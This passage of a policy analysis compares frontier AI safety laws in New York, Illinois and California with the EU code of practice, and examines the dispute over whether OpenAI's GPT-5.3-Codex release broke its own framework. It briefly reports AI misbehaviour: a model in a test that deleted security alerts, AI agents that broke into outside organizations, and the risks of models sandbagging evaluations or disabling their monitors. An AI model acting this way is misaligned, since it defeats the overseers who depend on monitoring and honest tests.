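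A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office to develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement. A company that didn't file for a year could be fined $365,000, less than a thousandth of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties for a company violating its framework, making a false statement or failing to report an incident.

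The RAISE Act authorizes the office to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as providing information about what happened after an incident or sending frameworks to the office. It does not mention a power to set minimum standards for the commitments in a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office as having "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", but the act's text supports a narrower reading, at least on rulemaking.

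The office could still define "in detail" under its power to implement the act. It might require every framework to state capability thresholds precisely enough for an outsider to test, name the tests, and identify the person who decides on a release. That rule would make Birch rewrite its sentence, but Birch could comply by writing in detail that its chief executive will read the test results, discuss them for an hour, and release the model unless persuaded otherwise.

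A rule that every developer must install a filter, or must set its biological threshold no higher than Alder's, would be much harder to defend. When the legislature spelled out what the office could add to the act, it mentioned only reporting and publication. It had also just deleted a duty to install appropriate safeguards and a ban on unreasonable risk. A developer challenging such a rule would argue that the office was restoring what legislators had removed. The office could reply that one of the act's stated purposes is for developers to take "due care" in proportion to the risks, but a statement of purpose is a weak basis for a new duty.

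So the office can probably set a minimum standard for how clearly a company describes its safeguards, but not for how good the safeguards are. It might also try to require companies to publish amendments before relying on them, though its power to do so is less certain. Such a rule would stop Alder from weakening its framework on April 1 and disclosing the change a month later, but Alder would argue that the act allows 30 days for disclosure.

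The law firm Davis Polk (2026), comparing the New York and California acts, notes that the office must notify the public of proposed rules and let it comment, and that the New York law has no whistleblower protections. The office will therefore have to rely heavily on what companies choose to tell it, unless employees are willing to come forward under other laws.

### The auditor in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Its framework requirement follows California's almost word for word, including the verb "approaches", and leaves out New York's demand for detail. Illinois also adopted New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers do not need a framework under it until January 1, 2028.

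The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it a significant obligation with no equivalent in the California or New York laws. Each year the developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Section 10 requires developers to write and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal risk assessments to the state, and avoid false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

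Illinois does not license these auditors or keep a list of approved ones. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. The act does not explain how to apply them to, for example, an experiment on whether a chatbot helps amateurs plan a biological weapon.

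To keep the auditor independent, the act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest that the people who worked on it had.

The Illinois act does not solve a common problem in auditing. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and can choose another one next year, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The act does not require companies to change auditors after some number of years, and it is unclear whether a lucrative consulting contract would count as a "financial interest". Companies would also have paid for their own inspectors under Braithwaite's scheme, but the chief inspector would have had to report to the government. In Illinois, the auditor has no duty to tell the government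 anything and gives its report to the company, which passes it on.

The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full versions of documents the company published with redactions. The company can make the auditor read them on its premises, limit note-taking and copying, and require confidentiality.

The audit report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
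- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the developer could improve its compliance;
- the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out its obligations;
- the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and the people involved.

The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

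The company may make the same kinds of redactions as in its other published documents, even when officials ask for access to the report. The drafting is a little odd, because another section exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests, but nothing in the audit provisions requires a company to provide one.

Even so, the audit could make the rest of the law easier to enforce. California's attorney general has to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a journalist or the company, whereas Illinois's will receive a signed report each year from an auditor who has seen the company's internal records. If the report describes a material deviation from the framework, the attorney general can sue for the breach. A company that skips the audit also violates the law.

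The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers might run a trial audit before then to find and fix problems before they become violations.

### A perfect audit of a useless framework

An auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises without considering whether the promises were any good. Suppose a third company, Cedar, promises never to release a model above its biological threshold without a filter that outside testers have failed to defeat. Under Cedar's framework, a model crosses that threshold only if it enables someone with no scientific training to create an entirely new pandemic virus, alone and at home, within a week. No current model can do that, so Cedar's rule restricts none of them, although it sounds as strict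 as Alder's.

Cedar tests each new model honestly, finds that it falls below the threshold, publishes the result, and releases the model with no filter. Each year, a compliance auditor would find that the framework covers all ten matters, that Cedar ran the tests it described, and that its public statements are true, which would be enough for Cedar to pass.

An adequacy reviewer would ask whether a model below the threshold could still contribute to a catastrophe. If Cedar's model gave a biology graduate substantial help in producing a known pathogen, it would cross Alder's threshold but not Cedar's. The reviewer might well conclude that Cedar's framework offers almost no protection, because Cedar could follow it fully and still help someone kill thousands of people.

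Illinois requires only the compliance audit. The report must describe deviations from the law's requirements and recommend ways to comply better. The auditor could criticize Cedar for giving its head of safety no authority to enforce the framework, because that concerns internal controls. The ten matters include reviewing, before a release, whether safeguards are adequate and using third parties to assess how well they work, but Cedar only has to describe its approach to both and follow it. The auditor checks that Cedar carried out its review but doesn't check whether the conclusion was right.

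A bold auditor might argue that because Cedar's document never leads to any mitigation, it does not meet the act's definition of a framework, which is the same as California's. An auditor chosen and paid by Cedar is unlikely to press that argument hard.

There is a reasonable case for limiting audits to compliance. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but judging whether the framework is adequate requires a standard for acceptable risk, and none of the three states has set one. Two competent reviewers might disagree completely about Cedar's threshold, which makes it hard to fine a company for failing an adequacy review. This is a weaker reason for having no adequacy review at all, since a reviewer could publish an opinion and the reasoning behind it without passing or failing the company.

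These audits are also hardest on companies that make precise promises. If Alder promises two weeks of outside testing and does ten days, its auditor has a deviation to report. If Birch promises only to consider appropriate safeguards, the minutes of a meeting will probably satisfy its auditor. The audit that California legislators cut from SB 53 would have partly addressed this by making auditors list every provision that was too unclear to check, but Illinois does not require such a list.

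### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have meanwhile given access to outsiders who might also look at adequacy. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

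OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are in some ways better than what Illinois requires. An assessor who works inside a company for months can notice things that an auditor who visits once a year would miss, and could say that Cedar's threshold was absurd if the scope of the assessment allowed it. METR also publishes its own reports, whereas in Illinois the company receives the audit report and publishes it.

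The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, though. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank cannot decline the examination. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. No law sets the scope of these agreements, obliges the companies to renew them, or makes rivals accept anything similar. An assessor who expects to need a company's cooperation again also has some of the same reasons to be tactful as an auditor who wants to be rehired. Illinois's audit is narrower, but a company cannot end it over an embarrassing report.

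A developer could combine the two by writing the assessors' role into its framework. A promise to give named outsiders continuous access would then be binding in all three states, and the Illinois auditor would have to check whether the developer had kept it. The developer could still amend the promise, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

### Three state laws as a national rule

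Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have effectively created a national standard, because developers offer their frontier models in these states as well as everywhere else. New York's act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A company in Texas whose chatbot serves customers in Manhattan, Chicago and Los Angeles has to satisfy all three laws. It would gain little by writing a weaker framework for everybody else, because it publishes its framework publicly online and its safeguards are usually part of a model that it runs for the whole country.

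Where the laws differ, it is simplest for the company to follow the strictest one. It can write its framework in the detail that New York requires, report incidents to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and undergo the Illinois audit. Any benefit also reaches users in Ohio, which has not passed such a law, and in California, where legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53.

The penalties also add up, but the total is small. If Alder broke its promise about the filter in April 2028, the attorneys general of all three states could sue. For a single first violation in each state, the maximum total would be $3 million, or 0.6 percent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The states could also interpret Alder's framework differently, so the same release could be a breach in one state and lawful in another.

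Governor Pritzker presented the Illinois law as a substitute for federal action, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that laws and bills in the American states and abroad repeatedly include a safety framework, its public disclosure and an assessment of the model's risks, and suggested that they could serve as a blueprint for a federal law.

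But this national rule has no minimum standard for safety. Cedar's framework would be about as acceptable in New York and Illinois as in California if Cedar described its absurd threshold in enough detail.

### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. According to Davis Polk, the order set out directives, including potential lawsuits against states, to check "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or persuade Congress to override it, which lawyers call preemption.

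New York finished its amendment and Illinois passed SB 315 despite the order. Levi and colleagues, writing after Pritzker signed the Illinois act, say the administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, but they don't mention a lawsuit against any of the three states.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on June 4, 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described a 269-page text, the Great American AI Act, that would require twice-yearly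 audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

The draft would probably suspend most of the three framework laws, since they regulate how companies build and test models. If the three-year suspension began on January 1, 2027, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement until 2030. Whether the public would be worse off depends on what the federal audits assess. Two adequacy reviews a year would be considerably better than one compliance audit, but two compliance audits would mostly repeat what Illinois already plans.

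House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, even though a Democrat co-wrote it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that negotiators working on a September 2026 Senate draft wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. New York's legislators had tried and failed to prohibit unsafe releases. If the Senate's version became law, the states would lose their framework laws, but federal law would restrict unsafe models directly, which neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act does.

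Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. The states have also prepared for a federal law that does not override their own laws. New York's office can let developers meet a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least as strict. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules also required independent audits at least as demanding as its own.

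## The European Union's code of practice: self-written frameworks with required contents

None of the three American state laws limits how dangerous a model may be when a company releases it. The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. The Act states this duty briefly, and a code of practice published in July 2025 expands it into a long procedure. A company that signs the code still writes its own framework and chooses its own capability thresholds, but it must cover four specified dangers, justify its thresholds to a regulator, and hold back any model whose risks it has not judged acceptable.

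### The AI Act and the Code

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is normally in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, a developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model's particular characteristics keep it from posing such risks.

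The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, so it is much wider than California's "catastrophic risk". Since August 2, 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

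The Act does not explain in any detail how to do this. The European Commission therefore had independent experts write a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) contains ten commitments. Signing the code and following these commitments helps a company show that it has obeyed the Act, but according to the chapter, this "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

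Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta has not signed. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Meta still has to obey the Act. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European technical standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Meta could therefore organize its safety work quite differently if it convinced the Commission that the result was adequate, but the Commission will probably still use the Code as its point of comparison. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, concludes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*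 that the Commission's AI Office expects companies to sign the Code or comply with its chapters another way.

### From a list of risks to a release decision

A signatory first writes what the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework, which must be in place at least two weeks before the signatory releases a model. The signatory must also carry out a full risk assessment before the release.

The assessment starts with identifying risks. Every signatory must consider four:

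- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must then look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or democratic processes, and write scenarios showing how each identified risk could cause harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent of the fourth item.

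Next, the company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It must test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and its testers must be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the relevant criminals would be. The testers must also guard against the model deliberately doing badly. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. SB 53 only requires a company to describe its approach to outside testing.

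The company then compares the results with its "systemic risk tiers", the Code's name for capability thresholds. For the four listed risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. The framework must outline the safeguards each tier would require. The company must also leave a safety margin. If Alder's new model falls just short of the biological threshold, but the testers suspect they missed some of its ability, Alder might have to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

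A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again. The Code gives examples of safeguards, such as filters and gradual release to vetted users, but doesn't require any of them. Its security requirements are stricter. A signatory must be able to protect its models from insiders and from a group roughly comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. It must use the specific protections the Code lists or substitutes that achieve the same ends.

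Finally, the company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release. The report must give the reasons the risks are acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can form their own view. The company also sends the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it.

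The public may see less under the Code than in California. SB 53 requires a company to publish its framework with limited redactions, while a signatory of the Code publishes only summaries of its framework and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| Matter | What the Code fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Four listed risks and a search for others | Which other risks it treats as systemic |
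| Thresholds | Measurable and based on capabilities | How high each one is |
| Testing | State-of-the-art methods and, usually, outside evaluators | The tests and the evaluators |
| Acceptable risk | A written justification and a safety margin | How much risk to accept and how wide a margin to leave |
| Safeguards | Appropriate, and robust against attempts to defeat them | The particular safeguards |
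| Security | Protection against specified attackers | Substitutes for the listed protections, and any higher goal |
| Release | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable | The finding itself |

The middle column contains several minimum standards, which are requirements for a framework's content that the developer cannot lower. Birch's promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" would not meet them, because it includes no measurable tier and does not outline what Birch would do when a model reached one.

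### Who can tell a company that its threshold is too lax

Cedar, the invented company whose biological threshold no current model could cross, would have more trouble complying with the Code than with California's law. Its threshold arguably has the form the Code requires, since it describes a measurable capability that no model has reached. But Cedar must also justify how using this threshold ensures that the risk is acceptable. The Code's description of biological risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A model that helps a biology graduate produce a known pathogen plausibly does that, even though it is far below Cedar's threshold.

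The AI Office could therefore tell Cedar that its threshold is too lax. It could demand Cedar's reasoning, run its own tests on the model, and require Cedar to reduce the risk. Having fully followed its own framework would not be a defense for Cedar, because the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks applies whatever the framework contains.

Under SB 53, that answer would be a nearly complete defense, because no California official has clear authority to rule that an honest, complete framework is too weak.

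A last-minute amendment would also help a company less. If Alder deleted its promise about the filter the day before a release, it would have to record the reason in a changelog and send the new text to the AI Office. It would still need to show that the model's risks were acceptable without the filter.

The AI Office's authority is limited, however. The Code does not make a company wait for official approval of its framework, and neither the Code nor the Act sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces, since companies retain discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Cedar could hire experts to defend its threshold, and the dispute might last longer than the model stayed on the market.

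The Code requires something like an adequacy review. At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory must assess whether its framework is appropriate for the risks and whether it has followed it. This assessment is broader than the compliance audit in Illinois, but the company carries it out itself.

### Whether a company may point to its rivals

Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without comparable ones. The Code has no such clause, and its rules for accepting a risk refer to the model's dangers, the uncertainty of the tests and the strength of the safeguards, but not to lost customers or a rival's release date.

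The Code does not expressly forbid a company from writing a competitor clause into its framework, though. The company would have to justify the clause as a way of keeping risk acceptable. That is difficult, because Alder's model does not become any less able to help an amateur make a virus when Birch releases a model that can do the same.

Alder might reply that its release adds little danger because an attacker can already use Birch's model. This argument has some merit, and the Code lends it slight support by suggesting that companies study the abilities of other models on the market. But the Code's test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and Alder's model might be cheaper or harder to monitor than Birch's. If the AI Office accepted this argument from everyone, each company could cite the others' releases to excuse its own.

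Two exceptions depend more directly on rivals' models. The first lets a company skip some steps if its new model is about as safe as a suitable reference model. A competitor's model can serve as the reference only if the company knows it thoroughly and has access to its weights, so a rival's closed model rarely qualifies. The second exempts a model from the Code's security commitment if anyone has published the weights of a more capable one. This is partly reasonable, because a thief gains less from stealing a model that is less capable than a free one, but it lets one developer's open release weaken other developers' duties.

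Competition can also make the requirements stricter. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. If one company develops a better test for biological risk, the others may have to match it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not use its enforcement powers for the first year, until August 2, 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).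 The maximum fine for a developer with €10 billion in turnover would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule despite a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the package postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

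The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the office wanted to know how developers protected models from theft by people or AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A company that ignores a request can face a further request and then a fine.

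In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their AI agents broke into outside organizations that summer. Both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

These cases may test whether the Act applies to a model before its release. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases publicly. The Code clearly covers development as well as release, and its security measures include isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves to outside systems. But if the exemption applies, the AI Office would struggle to penalize a signatory for neglecting these commitments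 during testing. SB 53, despite its weaknesses, expressly requires a framework to cover the risks of internal use.

By early December 2026, requests for information were the only reported enforcement against developers of these models, with no reported fines or recalls. The Commission prefers to hold technical discussions with companies first and use its formal powers only if those fail. That may be sensible in a new field, but nobody yet knows whether the AI Office would reject a powerful company's threshold.

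### Outdated rules and paper compliance

Critics of required contents worry that rules written in 2025 will suit only that year's models. Some of the Code's details could become outdated. For example, the attacker it uses as a reference has a team of about ten people and a budget of €1 million, a description that will be less useful as AI agents do more of the hacking. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology changes so fast.

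Most of the Code is less rigid than this objection implies. It requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" without naming them, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be good enough now. Companies must keep their frameworks up to date, and they may replace listed security measures with others that achieve the same result. Under the Code, readers should also interpret its provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company would therefore struggle to defend an obsolete test by arguing that it once complied.

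This flexibility makes the other common criticism more serious, because the less a rule specifies, the easier it is to satisfy with documents. Martino Lena points to OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which the company counted the model's refusals of dangerous requests as successes, on the assumption that it could have carried them out. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but nothing in the published report distinguished it from a purely technical decision. A less cautious company could make its model look safer by making the opposite choice just as quietly.

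Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgments and require each developer to explain its choice at each one. Officials could then see, for example, that Cedar's biological threshold was far higher than any other developer's. This would give the AI Office a much better basis for objecting, though it would not make Cedar lower the threshold.

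The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. The Code itself suggests assigning oversight of risk to a board committee and monitoring to a senior executive who does not also run research or products. These are reasonable precautions, but a company could complete the whole checklist and still release a dangerous model.

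The AI Office can test models itself instead of relying on developers' documents, which is the best reply to the charge that developers comply only on paper. Signatories have also promised not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow the rules for publishing their findings. It is uncertain whether the office can test models often enough. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 38 people on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

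## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute: who decides whether a company broke its own framework

The EU's AI Office can tell a company that its framework is too weak, but California's attorney general can only examine whether the company followed it, which can be hard to determine. On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required. This was the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53.

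OpenAI denied violating the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quoted the company as "confident in our compliance". OpenAI and the watchdog mostly agreed about what the company had done, but disagreed about the meaning of one entry in a table.

### The disputed entry

The table is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company had last revised in April 2025. A model counts as "High" for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, the table calls for security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers and, when the company uses the model internally on a large scale, safeguards against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It might, for instance, disable the software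 that monitors it while employees are using it for their work.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out. The model met the preset marks on all three of the company's hacking tests. It completed 80 percent of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

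OpenAI added safeguards against misuse, including identity checks for some users and an automated monitor that blocks dangerous answers. But The Midas Project's allegation concerned safeguards against misalignment. For those, OpenAI disclosed that it monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes.

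The company explained in a note why it thought it did not need one. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High cybersecurity rating alone triggered the misalignment safeguards. It had meant to require them only when that rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him, Nolan reported.

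| Text in force on February 5, 2026 | If a High rating is enough (the Midas Project) | If the model must also have long-range autonomy (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard, with details in an appendix: "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when internal use is large-scale | The only condition is the scale of internal use | The entry applies only to the risk described beside it |
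| The risk beside it: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model could get past OpenAI's controls | This explains the safeguard without limiting it | This supplies the missing condition |
| A separate entry on autonomy: a potential response is a misalignment safeguards report if the model is High in any tracked category | This extends the duty to other dangers, such as biology | This confirms that autonomy is the trigger |
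| The appendix: "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one way to show that safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI must first demonstrate the lack of autonomy | A model without autonomy poses little of this risk |

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The entry already contains one condition, large-scale internal use, and OpenAI could easily have added autonomy as a second. OpenAI's reading also makes the entry almost redundant, because the separate entry on autonomy already covers autonomous models that are High in any category. And under the appendix, OpenAI can meet the requirement by proving that a model lacks autonomy, which would be odd if the requirement never applied to models without it.

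OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguard would serve little purpose for a model that cannot act alone for long. Under the framework, staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying plausible ways for the harm to happen, and there are few with such a model. The safeguards are also described as "guidelines" in the table's heading, although this one begins with "Require".

The ambiguity was noted before the release, so OpenAI did not invent it as an excuse. An April 2025 commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the framework "unclear" on whether autonomy was the crucial trigger for the misalignment safeguards. Its writer was scathing about OpenAI in general and had no reason to help the company. But the commentary concluded that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" did trigger those safeguards.

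### Could the model act alone?

Even on OpenAI's reading, it matters whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for it.

The available evidence was mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security firm. But OpenAI wrote that the model's progress in other simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of these, the model set off security alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system, and deleted the alerts. A US government testing center found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global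 benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

None of this proves that the model could have carried out a major cyberattack by itself. But OpenAI applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule out that level of ability. Without robust tests, it could hardly rule out long-range autonomy either, but there it took the lack of evidence as sufficient reason to treat the model as lacking that ability. The framework does not clearly demand the same caution for both abilities, so this inconsistency may not be a breach, though it makes the lenient reading of the framework look convenient for OpenAI.

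### What the attorney general has done

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law, but it would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, the office had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court had ruled on which reading was right.

The California Attorney General's Office has pursued OpenAI over a different matter, an attack by the company's AI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The office opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that the office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. The office sued OpenAI on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair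 competition and public nuisance laws in the caption, not SB 53, though it alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The office's silence about GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't mean it accepts OpenAI's reading. Because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the office may have decided that a long case about one table entry was not worth its lawyers' time.

### Why unclear rules suit the company that wrote them

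A company that interprets its own rules can benefit from leaving them unclear. Suppose Birch promises "enhanced monitoring for highly capable models" before it knows how capable its next model will be or how much work the monitoring will take. A clear rule would commit Birch at that point, but this one lets it decide later. If the monitoring turns out to be easy, Birch can read the promise strictly and take credit for keeping it. If the monitoring would delay a release by two months, Birch can decide that the model isn't "highly capable".

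OpenAI probably did not plan this, since it wrote the disputed entry months before California passed SB 53, when it had little reason to expect a court to read it. Companies drafting frameworks now expect courts to read them, and can protect themselves by writing more precisely or more vaguely.

Most frameworks also leave the company to resolve doubts. Under the OpenAI framework, a Safety Advisory Group decides whether an ambiguous case is covered. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions, and can act without the group, although the board may reverse those decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

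A later dispute also depended on loose wording. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's newer framework sorts models into risk tiers for four kinds of danger, but the company had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it can argue that it did not have to assign one every time.

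### How a court might read an unclear framework

SB 53 does not specify who should interpret a framework, but a court could hardly treat the company's view as final. Otherwise, the duty to comply could be enforced only when the company agreed that it had broken its framework.

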